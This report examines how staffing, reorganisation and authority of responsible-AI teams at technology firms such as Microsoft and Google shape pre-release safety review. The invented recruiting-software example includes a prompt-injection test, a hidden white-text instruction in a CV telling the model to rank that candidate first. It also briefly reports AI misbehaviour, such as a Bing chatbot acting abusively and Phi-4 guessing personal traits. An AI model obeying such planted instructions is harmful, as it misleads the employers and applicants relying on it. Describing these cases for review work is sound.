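# How responsible-AI staffing affects safety review before release in technology firms

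## What is a responsible-AI team, and what does it do before a release?

A responsible-AI team is a group of employees whose main job is to find and reduce the harms of their company's AI products. Companies give these teams many names, including AI ethics, responsible innovation, safety and preparedness. Much of their work is the pre-release safety review, the checks a company makes on a model or product before people outside the team that built it can use it. Some of these teams are large. Microsoft had 400 people working on responsible AI, more than half of them full-time, after it added 50 in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

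Since 2020, several technology companies have cut their responsible-AI teams, split them or moved their members into product groups. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, listed Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter, although Google disputed its place on the list. People have strong opinions but little data on whether companies that do this review their products less well, and whether their employees still speak up about dangers. Answering these questions first requires knowing what the teams do and what a good review would look like.

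### Four kinds of team

A policy office writes the rules that the rest of the company must follow. Microsoft's is the Office of Responsible AI, which advises teams on legal requirements and defines who is responsible for what. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the office also leads the review of the most sensitive products, so it is only partly a policy office.

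A central review team examines products from across the company and reports to managers outside the product groups. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum run by Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves new models, and risk experts review applications centrally. Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose staff attack a product the way a hostile user would, also works independently of the product teams. Other central teams can only advise. The ethics group that Microsoft dissolved in early 2023 answered product teams' questions about how to apply the company's principles and left the product teams to act on the answers.

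Embedded reviewers sit in a product team and report to its managers. They hear about plans early and know the product well, but the people they work for want to launch it. Since 2020, Microsoft has had "champions" in its product groups who help colleagues apply the company's rules day to day. For some champions this may be a side duty, in which case they only loosely fit the definition of a responsible-AI team.

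Research and catastrophic-risk teams study dangers that reach beyond any single product, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers use the test results in applying their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When it launched Gemini 3, it published a report on how the model compared with them and why the company judged it safe to release.

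A company can have all four at once, so readers can't tell from a headline about a cut ethics team what remains. Bove reported that when Microsoft dissolved its ethics team, the policy office stayed and some of the team's members moved to product teams.

### One product goes through review

Suppose a company sells recruiting software. Its engineers have built a feature that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and they want to ship it in three months.

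The review starts with intake, when the product manager fills in a form describing what the feature does, who will use it, which model it runs on and what data goes in. At Microsoft, employees answer a small set of factual questions and software directs them to the requirements that apply, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Product groups there submitted nearly 2,500 cases involving generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) between July 2025 and June 2026. In the imaginary company, a manager who never fills in the form may get no review unless a reviewer happens to hear about the feature.

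Next comes the risk rating. Microsoft sends a product to a stricter "Sensitive Uses" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do one of these things:

- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict a person's human rights

The company handled more than 450 such cases in the same twelve months. A tool that ranks job applicants clearly meets the first criterion, but the rating depends on what the manager wrote. If she had described the feature as a tool that "summarises applications", it might have received a lighter review at every later step. Microsoft has added quality checks on its own routing, presumably to catch this sort of error.

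The product team then writes its release documents. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Those with established release procedures described similar sets of documents: a risk or impact assessment, performance and fairness figures, and comparisons with benchmarks. Some said senior leaders read the documents closely and asked whether the team had included only flattering data.

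Testing follows the paperwork or overlaps with it. The recruiting team runs its own tests, and then the reviewers run theirs. The reviewers submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They also hide an instruction in white text in a CV, telling the model to rank that candidate first. Suppose they find that the names make no difference, that the hidden instruction sometimes works, and that applicants with a career gap drop several places.

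For example, Microsoft's testers checked whether Phi-4, one of its small models, would guess personal traits from a speaker's voice. Microsoft reported in 2025 that the model did so in 27% of the test prompts, and that the rate fell to 0.4% after the team added an instruction not to.

The reviewers then list the changes they require. The recruiting team has to strip hidden text and fix the ranking of career gaps before launch, but tests in other languages can wait for the next version. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that reviewers likewise insisted on essential changes before release and gave slower ones a lower priority. Some changes make the product less useful in other ways. Microsoft made a filter more sensitive in one of its image generators to lower the chance that the model would depict children in worrying situations, and accepted that the filter would also block some harmless pictures.

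The feature then needs sign-off, which may come from a named reviewer, a committee or an executive. Many companies also require separate approvals for privacy, security and accessibility.

Strictly speaking, checks after release are not part of a pre-release review, but they show whether it worked. The recruiting company might give the feature to five customers first, read the logs and complaints for two months, and only then open it to everyone. Microsoft similarly released Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and manage calendars, to an early-access programme in late March 2026 before its general release in June.

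### Five measures of a review

Nobody can confidently count the harm a review prevents, which would be the obvious way to judge it. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed found it hard to put a value on averted harms, even when a product had changed at their urging. But one can measure the review itself in five ways.

Coverage is the share of launches that get a review. Calculating it takes both the number of reviews and the number of launches, and companies are more willing to publish the first. Microsoft's 2,500 cases would be about 96% coverage if it had 2,600 launches, but 25% if it had 10,000.

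Time per launch is the hours reviewers spend divided by the number of launches they review. Headcount is a poor substitute for those hours, because Microsoft's 400 included people who did responsible-AI work only part of the time, and some of the full-time staff were presumably writing policy or building tools.

The test of a reviewer's independence is whether their boss also has to meet the launch date. Independence could be measured as the share of review hours worked by people who report outside the product group.

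Blocking authority is the power to stop or delay a release, rather than only advise on it. Microsoft has committed in writing to pause development and deployment of its most capable models if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. This commitment is in its entry in the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of company statements collected by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. An actual case of someone stopping a release would be better evidence of blocking authority than a written rule. But the number of blocked releases is hard to interpret, because product teams that expect a veto may fix problems beforehand, so a strong reviewer may block nothing.

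The last measure is the share of required changes that the product team makes by the agreed date. A company can do well on the other four measures and fail on this one if the team keeps postponing changes to the next version. Organisational researchers call this decoupling, a gap between a company's stated policy and what it does, or between what it does and the result.

The five measures can move in different directions. Suppose the recruiting company moves a third of its central reviewers into product teams without cutting any jobs. Total review hours stay the same, but independence falls. The share of changes made might well rise, since the reviewers now sit beside the engineers responsible for making them. Anyone who describes such a move as weakening or strengthening the review therefore needs to specify the measure.

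### What a staff cut does to the hours

In this invented example, a company makes 600 launches a year and has 30 reviewers. Each reviewer has 1,600 hours a year for reviews, or 40 weeks of 40 hours after holidays, training and meetings. That makes 48,000 hours in total, or 80 per launch, which is two weeks' work for one person. If the company cuts the team to 6, it has 9,600 hours, or 16 per launch, which is two days' work.

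The company can respond by reviewing fewer launches, spending less time on each, or requiring less of each review. For example, suppose the 80 hours used to consist of 10 for reading documents, 45 for the reviewers' own tests, 20 for agreeing changes and checking them, and 5 for sign-off. If the reviewers rely on the product team's tests and stop following up on changes, the review takes only 15 hours.

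| Invented case | Reviewers | Launches reviewed | Hours per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 30 | 600 | 80 |
| Fewer launches | 6 | 120 | 80 |
| All launches, same checks done faster | 6 | 600 | 16 |
| All launches, no tests or follow-up by reviewers | 6 | 600 | 15 |
| Full review for the 60 riskiest, a short one for the rest | 6 | 600 | 80 for 60 launches, about 9 for 540 |

Dropping the tests is the hardest change to spot from outside, because every launch still has a form, a set of documents and a signature, and coverage stays at 100%. Sorting by risk, in the bottom row, may be the sensible choice if the ratings are right. But a reviewer with 9 hours for a launch rated low-risk has little time to discover that the rating is wrong.

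Review time per launch can also fall without any dismissals. If the 30 reviewers stay and launches double to 1,200, each launch gets 40 hours. Microsoft's generative-AI cases rose from a little over 1,300 in 2024 to nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. Unless review hours grew by about as much, time per case fell. Over roughly the same period, the company simplified its intake and built tools to help teams prepare. These changes may have saved effort without weakening review, so the case counts alone don't show whether review got worse.

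### Why cause is hard to show

So a staff cut could weaken a review, and the arithmetic shows how. Showing that one did is much harder, for three reasons.

The same pressure can cause both staff cuts and weaker reviews. A company short of money may dismiss reviewers and shorten reviews in the same quarter, and a company worried about a rival may hurry its launches whether or not it cuts staff. Both pressures were present in early 2023. Technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since the previous year, by Bove's account, while the largest of them raced to respond to ChatGPT. If reviews got worse that spring, either the loss of reviewers or the rush to launch might be the reason, and comparing reviews from before and after the layoffs would not show which. A better test would compare two product groups in one company, working to similar deadlines, where only one lost its reviewers.

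Harm can also lead companies to hire, because a public failure gives them a good reason to add staff. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to said that handling a crisis well had justified investment in their teams. The companies with the most reviewers could then have the worst records, and a simple comparison would make reviewers look useless or even harmful. More staff also find more faults, so a company with nobody to read reports would record far fewer cases. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 reports in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases.

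Outsiders see only what a company publishes and what leaks. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the public document on a model's abilities, limits and tests (some developers call theirs a system card). Google had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose this kind of information. A spokesperson answered that the model had gone through pre-release testing, which may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check it. Leaks fill some of the gap, but they are skewed towards ignored warnings, because an employee whose warning was ignored has more reason to call a journalist than one who quietly got a launch delayed by a month. Researchers who interview staff get a more balanced picture, but many of the people who talked to Ahlawat and colleagues asked them to keep their team or employer private. This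 protects the speakers but prevents anyone from matching their accounts to a particular company's staffing or launches.

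## How do these teams get a product changed, and what stops them?

Responsible-AI teams seldom own a product, so they usually have to persuade the people who do. Staff interviewed since 2019 describe similar experiences. They can usually find a problem and often measure it, but they need someone else's agreement to fix it.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) held 26 interviews at 19 organisations in late 2019. Of the people they interviewed, 14 worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it on top of their official job. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) held 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible-AI workers at technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed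 their 26 practitioners between February and July 2023, during the layoffs, and several of them lost their jobs before or after the interview.

Two later works help to check these accounts. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) got the product side's view by interviewing 25 product managers and surveying 303 people in product roles. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry.

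### Product managers control time and money

A product manager decides what a product should do next and gets engineers, designers and others to deliver it on schedule. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought product managers held most of the power. Testing a product for fairness takes staff time, and fixing the problems found may require a new dataset. When leaders had not set aside money for this work, ethics staff tried to persuade the product team to fund it from the project's budget. One former employee of a big technology company said teams liked her suggestions but told her they had no time before launch. Senior leaders set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations.

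An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team refused to restrict a feature it wanted to sell, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. The scientist summarized the instructions for a major launch, then three months away, as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but these did not give the ethics team the authority to block a release. The scientist still thought product managers should have the last word, because they also have to consider cost and usefulness. Several other interviewees saw their job as supplying information and left the decision to others.

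Product managers themselves described having less power. Those who spoke to Smith and colleagues said they upheld standards set by senior managers and looked to those managers for decisions on ethics. Some, mostly at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethical questions. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". A responsible-AI team can therefore make product managers less careful if they assume from its existence that someone has checked. A concern can also be passed upwards without anyone ruling on it if engineers think the product manager decides and the product manager thinks a vice-president does.

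The two accounts fit together if product managers control their engineers' time but not the launch date. In the imaginary recruiting company, the manager can put two engineers on the career-gap problem this week. She can also refuse the reviewers a delay on her own, but she needs a director's support to agree to one. She probably wants a promotion too, and one product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended on shipping products.

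### Reviewers often arrive late

Ali and colleagues heard that reviews went well when product teams came to the ethics staff during design, because the advice could still shape the project. More often, teams came after training the model, shortly before release. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end. The interviewee had adapted by focusing on fixes a team could still make at that point and spending less time recommending slower ones, such as collecting new data.

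The fixes available to a team depend on how much time is left before launch. Suppose the recruiting model ranks people with career gaps lower because it was trained on the decisions of managers who disliked gaps. Six months before launch, the team could collect better training data, but two weeks before, about the best it can do is hide employment dates from the model, which also hides how much experience each applicant has.

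Late fixes can cause new problems. At one company, staff introduced a company-wide list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. Another of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees thought product teams would choose quick fixes nine times out of ten if responsible-AI staff had no part in the decision.

Some of the lateness comes from how companies plan. Product teams set goals for periods of two weeks to three months, while ethics staff want to prepare for problems much further ahead. Some teams keep their release dates secret even from colleagues. Reviewers may also lack a version to test. One team had to write its own scripts to collect a product's outputs because the product team had not given it suitable access.

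Company-wide rules may also matter most late in a product's development. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of disability inclusion, draws on interviews with 25 AI practitioners at one large software company. Their own team's policies usually guided their daily work, and they dealt with the company's processes especially around launches and compliance reviews. If a central team mainly sees products at those points, it will get involved late even when everyone follows the rules.

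### Harms are hard to put into numbers

Technology companies set many of their goals as numbers. At some, managers judge staff by how much they improve one main figure, often called a North Star metric, which rarely accounts for harm.

Ali and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team's job was to show that making the platform slower or less convenient could be worthwhile. They had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by changing it, and he never saw anyone do this. The company's data systems didn't support the analysis well, and without proof the company kept putting engagement first.

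In 2019, most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed already named the lack of suitable metrics as one of their biggest problems. Those in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost. Some thought a misleading metric was worse than none. Engineers wanted numbers too. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended software that compares a model's performance across demographic groups, they asked him whether the target was 80% or 85%. The software can measure a gap between groups, but people have to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and the law often sets no limit.

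Delay looks worse than it is because its benefit is hard to measure. Suppose that postponing the recruiting feature by a month costs $300,000 in subscriptions, a figure the sales team can defend. In return, some qualified people with career gaps get interviews they would otherwise have missed. Nobody knows how many, so those arguing for delay at the launch meeting have no figure to compare with the lost subscriptions. These applicants aren't the company's customers, and most would never learn why they were turned down.

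Some product teams also assumed that fairness work would make their models less accurate. One interviewee who worked in trust and safety (the staff who deal with abuse on a platform) said that this hadn't happened in practice, though that is only one person's experience.

### Reorganisations break working relationships

Staff who can't insist on a review depend on the people they know. Sixteen of the 26 people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said it was important to build relationships with product teams, often to find out what those teams were planning. One researcher, among the first to join a new ethics team, relied mostly on "folk knowledge" to learn which products the team should examine and which it couldn't yet. A staff member in Ali and colleagues' study would ask around about who had influence in a product team, then make sure those people were in the room when he presented his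 results.

A reorganisation can undo this work even if nobody loses a job. The reviewer has to find out again who makes decisions and earn their trust, and the new manager may never have agreed to what the old one promised. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said reorganisations were frequent. The intern had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating their projects. He thought managers were experimenting with the company's structure the way they tested changes to the platform.

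The evidence that reorganisations cause a loss of knowledge is a little firmer than the evidence that they damage relationships. Ali and colleagues presented broken relationships as a possible result, and their main example is one intern. Ahlawat and colleagues found a similar loss of knowledge from another cause, the departure of the developers who built the models. Some models had incomplete documentation, and nobody understood them from end to end.

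Companies can also cut staff while nominally keeping their work going. One volunteer said their company laid off a senior employee who worked full-time on AI ethics, then informally asked the volunteer to continue some of that work. None of these researchers followed a group of reviewers through a reorganisation, so the interviews don't show how many reviews got worse or for how long.

### Raising a concern becomes a personal risk

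When a company has no procedure for stopping a launch, anyone who asks for a delay has to do so as an individual. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected that he would be the one to notice a serious problem around launch and would have to become a whistleblower without protection. He said companies put this pressure on people who were often too junior to make such decisions. Another interviewee said that calling loudly for a slower launch was risky because the process included no way to do so.

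Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalised backgrounds often felt this pressure more. Some had faced discrimination and felt they had to speak up, then had to stay diplomatic when colleagues responded harshly. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

Several people told Rakova and colleagues that coworkers listened to their concerns because of their seniority, which suggests that the same concern from a junior employee might have no effect. Volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers to investigate models that were about to launch.

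These accounts describe fear of retaliation more than recorded cases of it, and none of the researchers counted dismissals or missed promotions. Fear alone may still keep an engineer quiet, and surveys on speaking up are a better guide than these accounts to how common that fear is.

### What gets a change made

When review is required, ethics staff have less persuading to do. At some companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, review was optional at first, and ethics staff had to chase teams to take part. It later became compulsory with the support of senior leaders, and teams now go through it alongside their privacy and security reviews. The optional period gave staff time to work out a good procedure. Product teams also had to think about harms in advance, because they knew the review was coming. Only a small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described such a formal process,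 but those who did usually approved of it.

Release documents matter more when someone with power reads them. When senior leaders question a team's data, the reviewer doesn't have to deliver the bad news alone. Product teams presumably learn to fill the documents in quickly if leaders never open them.

Some ethics teams build their measurements into the company's testing systems. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. If the testing system also calculates fairness or toxicity, engineers see those figures beside the business ones without asking for them. This lets a small team reach many products. But nobody has to act on the figures. One person whose team had added a fairness metric said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

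Reviewers also choose their arguments. Regulation was the most effective, according to Ahlawat and colleagues. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives. Others make the gentler argument that a change will improve the product. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and offered to help them make a better product instead. Product teams also let ethics staff change their products more freely during elections and public unrest. One engineer's work on sensitive content for such periods led to a project that extended beyond them.

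Ahlawat and colleagues also recommended giving ethics teams their own engineers. Product teams agree more readily when the reviewer can offer to do some of the work.

In Smith and colleagues' survey, people who said their senior leaders were committed to responsible AI had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of reporting each of eight practices, such as audits and bias testing. A policy on the responsible use of generative AI was associated with 14.4 times the odds of adversarial testing, or red-teaming.

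A ratio of odds can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, 14.4 times the odds would mean that about 43% of those with a policy did, which is between eight and nine times the share. The policy may not have caused the testing, since a company that worries about attacks is likely to both write a policy and test. Respondents reported both the policy and the testing themselves. About half chose "product manager" as the best description of their role, and only a fifth worked in information technology.

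None of these methods gives a reviewer the authority to block a release. Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that no other consideration could overrule. They also wanted the company to ask whether it should use AI for the task at all before discussing how to make the system fairer.

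### Minimum viable ethics

These methods influence which problems get attention. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version a company can release and then improve. Ethics work goes ahead when it helps the company obey the law, improve a product or get out of a crisis. A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to start work that carried no near-term legal risk and made product results much worse.

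At several companies, ethics teams moved towards legal compliance and had fewer resources for other concerns, such as explaining a system's decisions to the people it affected. Work on problems that affect few users is also hard to justify. One engineer wanted to promote better local content on civic issues, but the product team objected that changing such a small share of content would not improve its main metrics.

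Protecting the company can harm users. Blocking any output that contains certain words for identity groups reduces the risk of an offensive answer, but people in those groups may find that the product can't talk about them.

Measurement runs into fewer of these obstacles than mitigation (the work of reducing a known harm). A reviewer can often measure how a model treats two groups without slowing anybody down. Fixing the difference may delay the launch, remove a feature or lower the product's main metric, so the product team has a reason to object. Ahlawat and colleagues noticed that interviewees could speak at length about finding and measuring problems but often admitted knowing little about the final decisions. Some who worked on generative AI said that people inside the company had known before a release about certain faults that dominated the news after it.

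Decoupling is least visible here, because the reviewers have done everything the policy requires and the product may not have changed.

Companies have some reason to make only the minimum changes. Reviewers' warnings are often speculative, and a company that fixed every possible problem would release nothing. Some of the ethics staff thought it reasonable to launch a product as an experiment and learn from how people used it. Others sincerely believed that an ethical product was one that worked well for everyone. Refusing a change could therefore be a good decision, depending on how serious the problem was, but the researchers had no independent way of finding that out.

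### What has changed since 2019

Much of the work is now more formal. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners before 2022 often described fairness testing as something individual advocates did on their own initiative or after a public incident. Since 2023, more of them have described established procedures and dedicated jobs, and some companies include good documentation in employees' performance targets. In one of the studies, the researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and the practitioners felt that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

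Support from the rest of the organisation has improved less, and nearly all the papers in the review mention a lack of it. More than 120 papers report that even practitioners with responsible-AI duties often lack the expertise or training to do them well. Practitioners also worry that documentation will become a compliance exercise. The product managers who spoke to Smith and colleagues still described unclear responsibility and rewards for shipping, much as ethics staff did in the older studies.

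The volunteers of 2019 no longer represent the field, but ethics staff still seem to negotiate from a weak position. Formal procedures might also have made gaps between policy and practice harder to see, since more companies can now point to a review.

### How far to trust the interviews

The samples are small, and the people in them chose to take part. Ali and colleagues interviewed about one in six of the people they contacted. Some who declined may have had the worst experiences and the strictest agreements, in which case the interviews understate the problems. But people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, which would lead the interviews to overstate the problems. All three research groups that interviewed ethics staff also found some participants through earlier ones, and people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

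Most of the evidence comes from responsible-AI staff. Only four of Ali and colleagues' 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. One of the four, a director, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias several times. That is reason to doubt his view of the company, but he may not be typical of the managers who turned a reviewer down.

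Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The teams may therefore have been more isolated than their members realised, although six acquaintances are too few to show how common that was.

Several of the researchers had links to the industry. Google funded Smith and colleagues' work, one of Ali's co-authors worked at Google Research, and five of the nine people who wrote the 2026 review work at Microsoft Research. Given these links, one might expect their findings to be more favorable to the industry than they are.

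The findings may not apply to every kind of team. The eight companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study mostly sold business software or ran social media platforms, and much of the work concerned fairness, harmful content and misinformation. Staff who test whether models can help with biological weapons may have clearer thresholds and more attention from executives, or they may face even greater pressure to launch.

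None of these researchers measured harm to users or compared reviews before and after a company cut its team, which is the most serious gap in the evidence. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Ahlawat and colleagues called for research on cause and effect, and proposed that companies, which could start now, record how often they approve an update even though a bias metric has crossed its threshold.

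## What happened when Microsoft and Google cut or split their teams?

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is journalists' reporting on Microsoft and Google, where employees described how their teams worked and what happened to them. The articles don't include yearly counts of the faults reviewers caught, so they can't show whether review got worse. Both teams had about 30 members at one time, but before they lost staff, Google's could stop a release and Microsoft's apparently could not.

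### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the Platformer article that broke the news of the team's closure. The team advised product staff on the company's principles, wrote rules where none existed and designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine the harms a product could cause. Most recently it had been looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's models into products across the company.

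In October 2022 Microsoft reorganised the team, leaving about seven people and transferring most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a meeting recording that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, corporate vice-president of AI, said the pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". He said much of the team would move as a result. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined. He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving", with more of the work happening inside product teams.

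The remaining members said a team of that size struggled to carry out its plans. About five months later, on 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team after all. The closure was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs.

The recording is unusually direct evidence that the same pressure was shrinking a safety team and rushing launches. If Microsoft's reviews got worse that winter, the loss of staff may not have been the reason.

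Microsoft opened an AI version of its Bing search engine to the public in early 2023, with seven people left on the team. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, wrote that its safeguards had failed to stop the chatbot from behaving "like a toxic creep". The reorganisation may not have been to blame, since neither Meyer nor Platformer reported that the team had reviewed the chatbot, and even a team of 30 might not have delayed the release. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, and a team that could only give advice would have had trouble arguing for a delay.

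### The warning about the image generator

Platformer reported that in 2022 the team tested Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. When members entered only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, they could hardly tell the results from the artist's own work. They described the problem in a memo and proposed several fixes, including blocking prompts that contained the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where artists could sell their work.

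Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in a handful of countries in October without adopting either of these fixes. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes.

The launch came in the same month as the reorganisation, so the team probably did its testing before it shrank. It had enough people to find the fault, demonstrate it and suggest what to do, but it lacked the power to insist. Ethics staff at other companies told interviewers about the same gap between finding a problem and fixing it. The memo's wording also fits those interviews. It described the damage that artists' complaints could do to Microsoft's brand as a risk "significant enough to require redress".

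The team also wrote that few artists had likely agreed to have their work used as training data. In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of another image generator, and accused it of improperly using more than 12 million images for training. The lawsuit shows that the team had raised a matter of current dispute, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft did anything wrong, since it concerned a different company. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, later took his own concerns about Microsoft's image generator to people outside the company.

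### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft responded to news of the closure by saying that its overall investment in responsible AI was rising, and that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on the subject in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Staffing apparently didn't fall at the end of that period, because Microsoft's responsible-AI staff grew from 350 to 400 during 2023. The closed team had seven people, equal to about 2% of the 350. By Platformer's count, three other groups at Microsoft still worked on AI risks.

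The Office of Responsible AI also kept the reviews with the most authority. According to Microsoft's entry in the OECD framework, product teams must notify the office of any sensitive use and then take extra governance steps. The office also defines "restricted" uses, which the company limits regardless of what product teams prefer. In a May 2023 report on AI governance, Microsoft described the Sensitive Uses programme and claimed that it had declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

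Microsoft also reported in 2025 that its review and red-teaming before deployment had covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release of its own small Phi models. The company has since rewritten its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that product teams follow, with contributions from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams. It also said it consulted more than 250 licensed clinicians before releasing Copilot Health, a tool for health questions. Companies choose which examples to publish, so the Copilot Health review was probably among the more careful ones that year.

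Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer in 2023 that Microsoft had spread ethical principles across the company when she visited some years earlier, but that this arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team in the centre. It is not clear whether her prediction has come true. The central office has grown and handles far more cases, but it does a different job from the ethics and society team that closed. That team helped designers think about a product while they were still shaping it, whereas the office mostly deals with products that somebody has already described on a form.

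For example, a tool like the image generator, which can copy a painter's style, might not meet any of Microsoft's criteria for a sensitive use unless a reviewer counts an artist's income as a life opportunity. Microsoft would still review it today because it is a generative-AI product, but the reviewer would have to think of the effect on artists without a nearby colleague whose job was to imagine such harms.

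Microsoft's case therefore gives little support to the idea that fewer people meant weaker control over releases, because total staff rose and the closed team had little formal authority. Microsoft more plausibly lost early advice, which the published review counts don't measure. One employee who lost their job said the closure had exposed both the business and "human beings" to risk.

### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

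People often cite two departures from Google as proof that the company punished its safety reviewers. Timnit Gebru left in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper that criticised large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Platformer and the news summary *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* described her exit as a firing, while Google said she had resigned. Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, another leader of its research on AI ethics.

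*Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported in February 2021 that Google had put its responsible-AI groups under one executive, Marian Croak, to try to stabilise them. Platformer reported that several more of the department's leaders left in the aftermath.

The dispute was about what Google's researchers could publish rather than whether to release a product, so it isn't evidence about the quality of pre-release review. It could still have affected reviewers indirectly, by making them more careful about what they wrote down or by driving away people who were early to understand the risks of language models. The interviews with ethics staff, many of whom mentioned Gebru, make such an effect believable, but they don't connect it to any particular release.

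### Google's Responsible Innovation team

Google's main product reviewers were in another group, the Responsible Innovation team. The fullest account of it is Dave's (2024) WIRED article, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google founded the team in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's algorithms to analyse drone footage. The company responded with a set of AI principles, and the team checked projects against them.

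Google's Responsible Innovation team had about 30 people. It gave feedback on most projects it reviewed but sometimes blocked those it thought breached Google's AI principles, including image generators and voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. Every project had to go through a privacy review, but most product teams did not have to consult the Responsible Innovation team, so it could miss risky projects.

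In 2023 the team carried out more than 500 reviews. If all 30 people had done nothing but review, and each had worked the 1,600 hours a year used in the invented example, the team could have spent up to 96 hours on each review. The real figure was presumably lower, since some of them wrote policy or managed others, but the team still appears to have had more than a few hours for each project.

One of those reviews was of Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. According to a Google report that Dave cites, the team's work led Google to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns, so that people would be less likely to treat it as human. This was a real change to a prominent product before the team was split up, but it was a small sacrifice compared with holding back a product that the company needed in order to compete. Stopping an experimental voice generator is probably also easier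 than stopping Bard.

Google had moved the team into the compliance unit of its global affairs division in 2022. The company described this as more centralised governance, but some members feared they would spend more effort protecting Google and less protecting consumers.

### The split in 2024

In January 2024 the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left her role, and Sara Tangdall, its lead specialist on ethics reviews, left for Salesforce. Google then divided the team. About 90% of its 30 members moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and the rest stayed where they were. Dave's sources said that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

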